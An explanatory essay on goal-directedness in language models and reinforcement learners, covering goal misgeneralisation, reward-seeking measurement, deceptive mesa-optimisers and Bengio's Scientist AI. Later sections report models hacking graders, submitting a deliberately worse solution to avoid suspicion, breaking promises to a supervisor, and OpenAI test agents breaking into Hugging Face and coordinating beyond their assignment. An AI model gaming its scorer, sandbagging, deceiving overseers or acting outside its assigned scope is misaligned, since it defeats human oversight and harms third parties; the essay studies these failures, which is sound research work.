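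This is a large concession, because if a language model can have the goal of finding a proof, then being a language model doesn't rule out having goals. The remaining question is what else the training has to include.

In 2026, Sutton discussed language models again in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He still called having a goal a central part of the mind, but he didn't return to whether language models have one. He praised them as an amazing scientific breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence. His main complaint was now that they stop learning when people start using them, because their parameters no longer change. Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab with Sutton, said the two of them didn't object to any amount of training before release.

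A system can have a goal without learning anything new. AlphaGo's parameters didn't change during its match against Lee Sedol, and a patient who can't form new long-term memories may still want a cup of tea and make one. Fixed parameters do limit how well a system adapts, and this limit counts against the system's intelligence more under Wang's or Chollet's definition than under McCarthy's.

Sutton also widened his exception for mathematics. He said that programs can plan in games and proofs because people supply the rules that determine what each step leads to, but that the field had no examples of a system that learned a model of what each step leads to and then planned with it. MuZero, which searched with a model it had learned, looks like a counterexample. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built from abstractions that the system discovered for itself.

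### Predictions that change what comes next

A goal doesn't have to be about changing the thing predicted. An astronomer's goal may be to find the correct date of a comet's return, and her work affects whether she finds it even though it can't affect the comet. Similarly, a next-token predictor can't change the token but does affect whether its prediction is right. Sutton himself told Patel that a general learner's reward should include something for increasing its understanding of its environment. But the handwriting classifier in the previous section also "aims" at correct answers in this sense, so a language model with only this goal would have very little in the way of goals.

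Sutton is right that the model's predictions have no influence on the text during pretraining, because the text already exists. After the model assigns probabilities to the next token, the training program scores them and continues from the token the human wrote, even if the model favored a different one. No update makes a token more likely because of what happened after the model produced it.

When people use the model, its outputs influence what happens next. A program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, so each token affects everything that follows. Someone may read the result and act on it. If the program also carries out commands in the text, a few words can delete a file or send an email.

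A language model's outputs have effects, so it could pursue an outcome if its training gave it a tendency to. Having effects is not the same as having a goal, since a slate falling from a roof can kill someone without having one. Pretraining doesn't select for useful effects, so any tendency to pursue outcomes at that stage must come from the training text.

Sutton's claim that there is no right thing to say fits some text better than other text. When the record of a computer session shows a request for 17 times 23, the next line is 391, and no person chose it. Weather logs and records of chess games also show what happened, so predicting them well means predicting events. But when someone asks whether to leave a job, the training text contains what people have told others in similar situations, not what this person should do.

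Li and colleagues (2023) trained a GPT model to predict moves in the board game Othello and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board, which influenced its predictions (described in Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*). This bears on Sutton's doubt that mimicry can produce a model of the world, because it shows that prediction can produce one. It does not show how far the method extends, since an Othello board has only 64 squares.

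### Predicting people who want things

The people who wrote a language model's training text were usually trying to do something, such as sell a car or win an argument. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued that a language model can infer the beliefs and goals of a passage's likely writer, and that these inferences shape how the model continues the text.

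An invented collection of chess games shows why training would encourage this. In half of the games, the player is trying to win and makes a good move 90% of the time. In the other half, a parent is letting a child win and makes a good move only 20% of the time. A predictor that treats all the games alike does best by always giving a good move a probability of 55%, which results in an average loss of 0.69. Taking the player's goal into account lowers the average loss to 0.41.

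Suppose a network learns to predict moves from unlabelled games. Half are played by people trying to win, who make good moves 90% of the time, and half by people who are not, who make good moves 20% of the time. After three good moves in a row, the odds that the player is trying to win are 0.9³ to 0.2³, or about 91 to 1, so the probability that the next move is good is 89%. After three bad moves, it is about 20%. Training therefore favours a network that keeps track of something that works like the player's goal, even though the loss has no term for goals.

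A system can represent someone's goal without sharing it, just as a detective can work out what a thief is after without wanting to steal. But if a program plays whatever move a language model predicts, the prediction is also the model's own move. Without any further training, the model will mostly play to win after three good opening moves and to lose after three bad ones.

The handwriting classifier could not adapt like this, and the imitating version of AlphaGo could do so only through its added search. A language model can switch goals because its examples include people pursuing both. It is limited to goals it can pick up from the text, and without search or further training it will pursue them about as well as the people it copies.

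In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest thinking of such behaviour as a chatbot playing a character. They illustrate this with twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A human answering the questions chooses the object at the start, but a language model can answer them all without having chosen one. If we generate its final answer several times from the same point, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers.

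On this account, the text so far leaves open many characters the system could be playing, and each new sentence rules some of them out. A want expressed in the conversation would belong to the character, much as the desire for revenge belongs to Hamlet and not to the actor.

The comparison with acting fails when the performance has real effects. An actor playing Hamlet carries a prop sword, but a chatbot playing a swindler can take someone's savings if it has access to email. Shanahan and his co-authors make this point themselves, so they don't offer role play as a reassurance. How well a character's goals predict the model's behaviour depends on how stable the character is. If the swindler disappears when the user changes the subject, its goals predict the behaviour only briefly. If further training makes one character appear in almost every conversation, that character's goals predict what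 the model will do in almost all of them, and we have less reason to say that they aren't the model's goals.

### Reinforcement learning on language models

Developers rarely release a chatbot straight from pretraining. They usually first train it to imitate examples of good answers, then train it further by reinforcement learning. In this second step, the situation is the user's request and the action is the model's answer. The reward usually comes from human ratings or an automatic check.

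To use human ratings, developers show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score $r$ so that the scores predict the choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Once the reward model predicts people's choices well, it can score millions of new answers that nobody has time to read. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the reward-weighted update from the first section makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

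Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward model's score as the language model drifts from its starting point. The penalty is a constant multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its original one. An answer that is now ten times as likely as before loses 2.30 times the constant. Without the penalty, the language model could settle on odd phrases that happen to score highly.

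The training now depends on how an answer affects its reader, or on a prediction of that effect. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) object to this dependence, arguing that it selects for outputs that steer people. They cite chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Automatic checks work for tasks such as mathematics and programming. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem whose answer is known, and two are correct. If a correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. The update makes the two correct solutions more likely, each with a weight of 0.75, and the six wrong ones less likely, each with a weight of 0.25. For a programming task, a computer can run the model's code against a set of tests. The model may also run commands and read their results before it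 finishes, and one reward at the end can then apply to the whole sequence of steps.

In this kind of training, a step the system takes becomes more likely because of what it led to, so the second and fifth steps of Sutton's argument no longer hold for these tasks. Some answers get more reward, so by his own standard there is a right thing to say. People choose the reward, but that doesn't affect his argument. He told Patel that a reward function is arbitrary, and that in chess the reward is for winning the game.

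Sutton's doubt about the physical world is harder to answer. Later in the interview, he argued that nothing in current training methods makes a network generalise well. If only one method solves all the training problems, he said, the network will find it, but if several do, nothing favours the one that also works on other problems. Patel answered that coding models were getting better at choosing designs that programmers like, even though many designs would work. Sutton attributed this progress to people, who keep adjusting a system until it generalises well.

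Even if the training works well, the reward only shows what outcome people specified, not what the trained model's behaviour aims at. The next two experiments investigate that aim by giving models a task and observing what they do.

### Stacking blocks

In many tests, a model that fails may lack either the ability or the inclination to succeed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

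$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average score on a task, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average score from random choices, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is an estimate of what the model would score if it used all its relevant abilities.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. A single measurement of a 10-centimetre block is therefore off by about 1 centimetre, while the average of ten is off by about 0.3 centimetres.

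To estimate $R_{\text{full}}$, the researchers gave the model a separate task in which it only had to report the height of one block. They recorded its errors, then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder averages 18, and the model averages 17. The model beats random by 2 centimetres and the simulated builder by 3, so the model's goal-directedness is 2/3, or about 0.67. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if its towers are as good as its measuring allows.

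The other tasks used the same approach. In one, the model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as close to equal as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while the program replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes added an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined everything, including the measuring.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most didn't use their abilities fully, even though no task had more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

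More capable models were not always more goal-directed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a requested pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out which towers to build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes in that larger task but scored close to the best that their abilities allowed.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked in a similar order when the researchers knocked down a half-built tower and recorded how much of it each model rebuilt. This suggests that the measure captures something fairly stable about a model. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement didn't bring it close to using its full abilities.

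These results partly support Sutton. The models Everitt and colleagues tested showed limited determination in carrying out their tasks. Everitt and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Hong, Levine and Dragan in which language models didn't pursue goals of their own in dialogue or steer a conversation towards an outcome over several turns. But the models Everitt and colleagues tested did act on the goal they were given, often nearly as well as they could.

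A low score might also reflect a different goal. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage measuring the same block a tenth time. Everitt and colleagues compare this to a person who balances doing a task against saving energy. They measured directedness only towards the goal in the prompt, so a model that scores low on building towers could still be consistently pursuing brevity.

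### Keys and doors

Arghal and colleagues had a language model navigate simulated grids and examined both its moves and its internal activations. They used GPT-OSS-20B, whose parameters OpenAI has released, so anyone can inspect its computations. The model saw the whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square by moving one step at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and in layout from empty rooms to dense mazes. The researchers ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids.

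The model made the best possible move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It was always right in empty rooms and right 66.6% of the time in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model's moves therefore depended on where the goal was, not merely on a learned preference for one direction.

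The researchers then added a key. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch the key to open it. It succeeded in all 100 runs. In other grids, they removed the door but left the key. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs but picked up the useless key in 17%.

This comparison resembles Kenton's test for agents, which is whether a system changes its policy when its actions have different effects. Without further training, the model mostly stopped collecting the key when it no longer helped. We'd expect this if the model was aiming for the goal square, whereas a model with a fixed habit of collecting keys would have kept collecting them.

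The key still affected the model's moves, though. In the grids without a door, 75% of the moves that took the model off the best route went towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal didn't always override this. If they are right, the 17% came from imitation, in a system that otherwise pursued the goal it was given.

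The researchers trained probes, which are small networks that read information from another network's activations. One probe predicted the contents of each square of the maze. It was right about 70% of the time using activations from just before the model began its written reasoning. It located the model and the goal only roughly, but its predictions were on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids. Another probe predicted the model's next moves. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% by chance. It got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by chance.

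The decoded maps may also explain some of the mistakes. On average across conditions, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the maze the probe decoded from the activations. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an imprecise internal map of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The figure needs a baseline for comparison, because some of the model's mistakes would look correct by chance even on a wrong map. In an open area, two of the four possible moves may lead towards the goal. The model's moves also fitted the real maze somewhat better than the decoded one, which suggests that the probe missed some of the information the model was using.

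A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers replaced some activations with ones from a maze in which the goal or the model was in a different place. This changed the model's choice of moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only in the text describing the maze or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had worked had no effect. The decoded maps therefore correlate with the model's behaviour but have not been shown to cause it.

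Neither experiment shows that imitation alone can produce a goal-directed system. In both, the goal came from the prompt, and OpenAI had trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning as well as next-token prediction. A better test would compare two copies of the model on the same mazes, one from right after pretraining and one from after reinforcement learning, much as DeepMind compared two networks of the same design, one trained on human games and the other on self-play.

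### A predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues think that models trained to imitate people may well pick up human drives such as self-preservation, which is almost the opposite of what Sutton claims. They also think that rewarding models for pleasing people makes this worse. They propose a system called Scientist AI that would make predictions without having goals. They start from a distinction Sutton also draws, between what someone would say and what is true.

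The first step is to relabel the training text. As *AI Safety* (2026) explains, the system treats a sentence such as "this product is safe" as evidence that a company made the statement on a particular date. It doesn't learn to reproduce the sentence or assume that the product is safe. Bengio and colleagues keep the plain form, with no source or date attached, for direct measurements, proofs, the results of running programs, and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate.

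Suppose half of all products of some kind are safe. A company calls its product safe 95% of the time when it is and 80% of the time when it isn't. An imitator asked to continue the company's brochure would write that the product is safe. A system that considers why the company said this would raise the probability of safety only from 50% to 54%, because the company would probably have said so even if the product were unsafe.

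The design centres on a network called the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true, given the evidence. A second component, the Explainer, proposes further statements that might help, such as the steps of a possible proof, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities too. When the data record that someone made a claim, the Explainer has to include the truth of the claim among the possible explanations. This trains the Predictor to estimate whether claims are true, even in areas where the data contain little except people's opinions.

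The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never favours a version of the Predictor because of the effects of its answers. A forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank and so come true. If developers scored the Predictor on how its published forecasts turned out, they might select a version that makes its forecasts come true. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by training on a fixed set of data. What happens after a forecast can enter the data for a later training run, but only as another observation.

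Their main result, from July 2026, is an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Both terms depend on grouping all possible Predictors by how well they do on the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can increase that share. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in each group, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

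These numbers are only an illustration.

 

Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small. To cause a serious disaster, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in many separate answers that fit together. Few possible Predictors would do this by accident, and training does not reward it. This argument is plausible if the errors are independent. If a harmful plan had to get past 20 safety checks and each had a 10% chance of failing, all 20 would fail only once in 10^20 attempts. But a single network's errors can share a cause, and one mistake in what it learned could affect all 20 checks.

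The proposal still needs a lot of engineering. Bengio and colleagues state what relabelling the text must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit behind the project, describes the assumptions behind the safety case as open to question and mentions experiments that could test them. In one experiment, LawZero found that existing language models could often identify the sentence at which researchers had altered their activations, but this doesn't test the Scientist AI design. LawZero (2026) announced on 27 July that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale.

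A network trained only to predict might develop a goal and give misleading answers to serve it. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to put its reasons into words, which people can check, and that sustained deception would make its predictions worse and so raise the loss. They acknowledge that the network could hold beliefs it can't express, so the problem isn't fully solved.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

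Even if the Predictor has no goals, someone can use it to build a system that does. Adding the short program from the second section, which takes the action with the best predicted result, would be enough. The goal would then be in the program, much as the goal of winning was in AlphaGo's search.

Bengio and colleagues accept this. Their guarantees concern goals that arise inside the Predictor, and they say the guarantees don't prevent anyone from using it as part of an agent. In their own design, separate code that people can inspect handles any actions, and the Predictor checks those actions for danger. *AI Safety* gives the example of a program that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the likely consequences before the program installs it.

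The check compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does nothing. Suppose the Predictor estimates the probability of a serious failure as 1 in 1,000 without the patch and 1 in 100 with it. The natural logarithm of the odds rises by about 2.3. If the limit on this increase is 1, the system does not apply the patch.

Someone who obtained the Predictor could raise that limit or remove the check. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the original proposal, argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (ways of acting on the world). A very good predictor would supply much of the intelligence, and a short program and an internet connection could supply the other two. The July 2026 theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents built on the Predictor. LawZero says its researchers are now working on such agents.

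## Why the goal a system is given may differ from the goal it learns

A reward depends on what a system does in the situations it meets during training. If two goals lead to the same actions in all of those situations, they earn the same reward, so the reward can't determine which one the system learns.

In CoinRun, a simple video game for testing reinforcement learners, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the far right, a player that aims for the coin and a player that just goes right will make the same moves and collect the same coins. The update rule in the first section uses only the action taken and the reward that followed, so training on these levels can't favour either player by rewarding it more. Which one the learner becomes depends on something else, such as which is easier for the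 network to learn.

### The coin and the wall

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network that saw only the screen and received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. A program generated many different levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few routes, but the program always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The trained agent reached the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

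In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one the reward was meant to teach. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of skill, in which the agent does nothing sensible. They made the distinction precise with Orseau's calculation of the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. In a small simulated maze, that probability was more than 99.9% for a policy that reliably walked to where the goal used to be, and about 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

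The agent could have been trying to go right or to reach the end wall, since either goal fitted its behaviour. To tell which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time.

The agent also had a value network, which predicted future reward and had learned something different. On 950 images from the game, its predictions were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with a permeable wall, its predictions were highest when the agent was touching the wall, before passing through. The part of the system that chose the moves took the agent right, however, so it is hard to say that the system as a whole had learned one goal.

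In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. During training, the agent could have earned the same reward by following either colour or shape, and the network happened to rely on colour.

An agent can also mistake a means for the end. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to pick up the pictures of keys that showed what it was already carrying. The language model that picked up useless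 keys in the previous section made a similar mistake, though it may have learned to do so from text.

Langosco and colleagues expect systems to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or provide more frequent feedback. They compare this to evolution, which selects for having descendants but produced people who mostly care about things like food and love.

### More varied training

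When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent went for misplaced coins far more often. Suppose a player that always moves right misses the coin in half of those levels. Its average reward would be 9.9, compared with 10 for a player that aims for the coin. Even a difference that small can change what the agent learns if it is consistent.

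*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment that had the same result when the coin was always at the end. Spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere. However, when Langosco and colleagues placed cheese within a region in the top right corner of a maze, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

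*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised correctly after it continued to learn in levels with misplaced coins, even though it received no reward information there. It needed access to these levels, which the original agent never saw before its test.

Designers can't always include the right variations, because they may not know which coincidences the system relies on. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes reducing the problem by changing the training objective. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy gets in a level and the highest reward possible there. A minimax policy keeps its largest regret as small as possible. In the example with 2% of coins misplaced, going right lowers the average reward by only 0.1, but its regret is 10 in every level where it misses the coin. Rare levels therefore count as much as common ones, provided that the training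 program can generate or find them.

### Bad rewards, wrong goals and aiming at the scorer

CoinRun's reward was correct, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. Other failures look similar but have different causes. Suppose a company trains a model to repair software and rewards it when a set of tests passes.

If the tests try only five inputs, the model may learn to write code that returns the right answers only for those five. The model then gets full reward for useless repairs because the company specified the reward badly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) calls the reward used in training a proxy for the "ground truth" reward that people care about, and notes that even automatic checks of code and mathematics are proxies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions an older example, in which a program playing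 a boat-racing game learned to keep hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

Now suppose the tests are thorough, but in every training project the bug was in the file edited last. The model may learn to rewrite whichever file was edited last. When a customer's bug is in a different file, the model will skilfully rewrite the wrong one and fail the tests. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues point out that a system with a badly specified reward scores well on that reward, whereas a system that has learned the wrong goal scores poorly on its training reward once conditions change.

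A model might instead learn to work out what the scorer checks and then satisfy it. Its repairs will be good as long as the tests are good. But if it comes to believe that the scorer counts comments, it will fill its code with comments, even for a customer who doesn't want them. Such a model gets high scores whether the reward is good or bad, so we can't identify its aim from scores alone. To do that, we have to change what it believes about the scorer and see whether its behavior changes.

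One of these failures can also lead to another. A weak test lets a model cheat, and if cheating earns reward often enough, the model may start looking for the scorer in other tasks.

### Does a system want its reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a reinforcement learner but is not necessarily what the learner wants. Many people assume that it is, since training raises expected reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would choose the reward over the pizza.

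CoinRun illustrates Turner's argument. The network's input is the image on the screen, which doesn't include the reward of 10. The training program uses that number to strengthen whatever computation has just taken the agent to the coin. In this case, it strengthened a tendency to go right. As with the spam filter's loss, removing the reward after training wouldn't change what the agent does. A reward can therefore express the designers' goal perfectly, in the sense of Bowling and colleagues, without becoming the goal of the trained system.

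Turner restricts this argument to methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy without a model of what its actions lead to. AlphaGo Zero's designers rewarded it for winning and built its search to compare moves by their predicted chance of winning, so it makes sense to say that this program does aim at its reward.

The CoinRun network had no concept of reward when training started, but a language model has already been trained on text about reinforcement learning, tests and graders (the automatic processes that score a model's answers) before reinforcement learning begins. If reasoning about the grader leads to better-scoring answers, training will make such reasoning more common. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) that tracking the grader works under almost any reward function, so they expect more reinforcement learning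 to make it more likely.

This objection doesn't refute all of Turner's argument. Reward still isn't a system's goal by definition, so we need evidence about the particular system to know whether it pursues reward. Examples of cheating aren't enough, because a model that marks difficult tests as "skip" may have learned only that one trick. Højmark and colleagues also distinguish a narrow habit of cheating from a general tendency to do what the grader rewards.

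### Learned optimisers

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a different account, which Langosco and colleagues summarise, of how a system could acquire the wrong goal. Training searches for a network that does well on the training objective. The network it finds may itself be an optimiser that searches possible actions or plans for those that do best by some internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues call this mesa-optimisation. The internal standard may differ from the training objective, because training selects networks only by their behaviour.

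A learned optimiser would be a network that developed a search of its own during training. AlphaGo's search doesn't count, because engineers wrote it. A navigation network, for example, might learn to compare possible routes by how close each comes to a green door, because the exit was always behind a green door in training. In a building with several green doors, it could plan a very good route to one that doesn't lead to the exit.

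Hubinger and colleagues also worried about deception. A learned optimiser that understood its training might behave well to keep its goal from being changed, then pursue that goal after training. Its good behaviour during training would then be little evidence of what its goal was.

One objection is that goal misgeneralisation doesn't require learned optimisation. The CoinRun agent could have learned a reflex to move right and jump over things, with no search and no stored goal. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate learned optimisation. They also note that, if an optimiser is defined broadly enough, every case of goal misgeneralisation counts as learned optimisation. Under that definition, the learned-optimisation account adds little. Under a narrower one, the account is a specific claim about what happens inside a network, and researchers would have to look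 there to check it.

The account also suggests that a network has a single internal objective, but the CoinRun system's policy and value network responded differently to the wall. The comparison with evolution is loose too, because natural selection acts on genes over many generations, while a training program directly adjusts the parameters that produce each action.

The claim that systems learn to search looks stronger for recent language models, which often write out several options and compare them before acting. But showing that a model searches doesn't establish what objective it is pursuing. It may be looking for a way to carry out the instructions it receives, with no lasting objective beyond them.

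### Language models that exploit their scoring

Reward hacking is completing a task in an unintended way to get a higher reward. Højmark and colleagues collect several recent examples. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model used intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. The detected rate of cheating was the highest METR had recorded for any public model tested with the same software. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

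In these cases the models clearly used information about the scoring, but their actions don't show whether scoring well was their ultimate goal. Some models mention graders in their written reasoning, but that reasoning may not be what causes their actions. Anthropic has looked inside its models for stronger evidence. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found an internal representation of the grader, and steering the model against it changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

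Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for a causal effect in another way, by changing what a model believed its grader rewarded and recording whether its behaviour changed to match. Telling the model directly wouldn't have worked well, because it might have recognised a test. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was openly given a choice between what the grader rewarded and what users wanted, it treated the choice as a test and did what users wanted.

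The researchers instead trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy of a model was trained on documents stating that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. For a second copy, the researchers swapped the preferences. They included users' preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too, and might then change its style to please users.

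They chose features of code with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Let $p$ be the rate at which a feature appears in code from the copy that believes the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, and let $q$ be the rate for the copy with the opposite beliefs. Their measure is the difference between the natural logarithms of the odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

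A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models they had each trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in nearly all cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the model had still moved towards users compared with the original.

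They then tested four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run trained only capabilities, with no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. At each stage, they made 36 altered copies to cover every pair of parties and every feature. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' preference for the grader rose on average during training, while their preferences between the other parties changed much less. The rise was clear in short Python problems but much less consistent in some longer tasks.

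In a further test, this one involving honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then faced a task it could complete only with that tool. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
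|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap, measured as a difference in log-odds, grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report.

The late model had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so telling it that the grader rewards completion changed little. When it was told instead that the grader rewards honesty, its behavior changed a lot, and most runs gave up the task that the leadership wanted done. This comes close to Turner's test of choosing reward over task completion. But both sets of documents made the early model more honest, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often, and the same effect might explain part of the late model's 9%.

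Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. In short Python problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Training a model to cheat can apparently make it more responsive to graders in general, though the size of the effect differed greatly between these two models.

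The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it thinks the grader wants. It can't show that the model wants approval for its own sake, because a model might please the grader to protect some other goal. The researchers deliberately count both cases as reward-seeking. They also can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured the grader.

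### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's early account that the agents had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". In August, OpenAI concluded that a main cause of the break-in was the agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions. It also found that agents had adopted goals from one another, and that some had stopped working on their own tasks to gain things useful to the group.

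METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. An AI classified 100 agents by their main motive, though the investigators didn't check its classifications closely. It classified about 60% as trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as trying to find solutions or other agents' records. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

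### Too literal, or a new goal?

On one reading, the agents pursued the goal they had been given, but too literally. OpenAI had set them tests, many of which could not be passed in the intended way, and the agents looked for any other way to pass. They set themselves subgoals, such as finding out how the scorer worked, but did not set their own ultimate goal.

This works only if the given goal was a passing score. The agents' instructions were to find a way to exploit a particular piece of software, and METR found that agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment. If the instructions were the given goal, the agents had abandoned that goal for the score that was supposed to measure it.

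On the other reading, a new goal had formed, either during training or during the incident. OpenAI found that related kinds of cheating had become more common over a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced them. This could have taught the model to aim at satisfying scorers. The agents already had answers that would have passed, according to METR, but they kept going because they mistakenly believed the scorer would check how they had got them.

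The best evidence that the agents had a goal beyond passing their own tests is that some of them helped one another. METR found that some risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to get information for the others. Many of these agents believed they could no longer complete their own tasks, so they had little to lose, but an agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to help. They may have carried over a habit of teamwork, since OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to cooperate.

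Neither kind of new goal is a clear case of a system setting its own goals. If training produced the aim of satisfying scorers, the model learned that goal and did not choose it. An agent that considered the group's project and decided to join it comes closer. If it joined for the group's sake and not to improve its own score, it set that goal itself, though this doesn't settle whether the goal is the agent's own.

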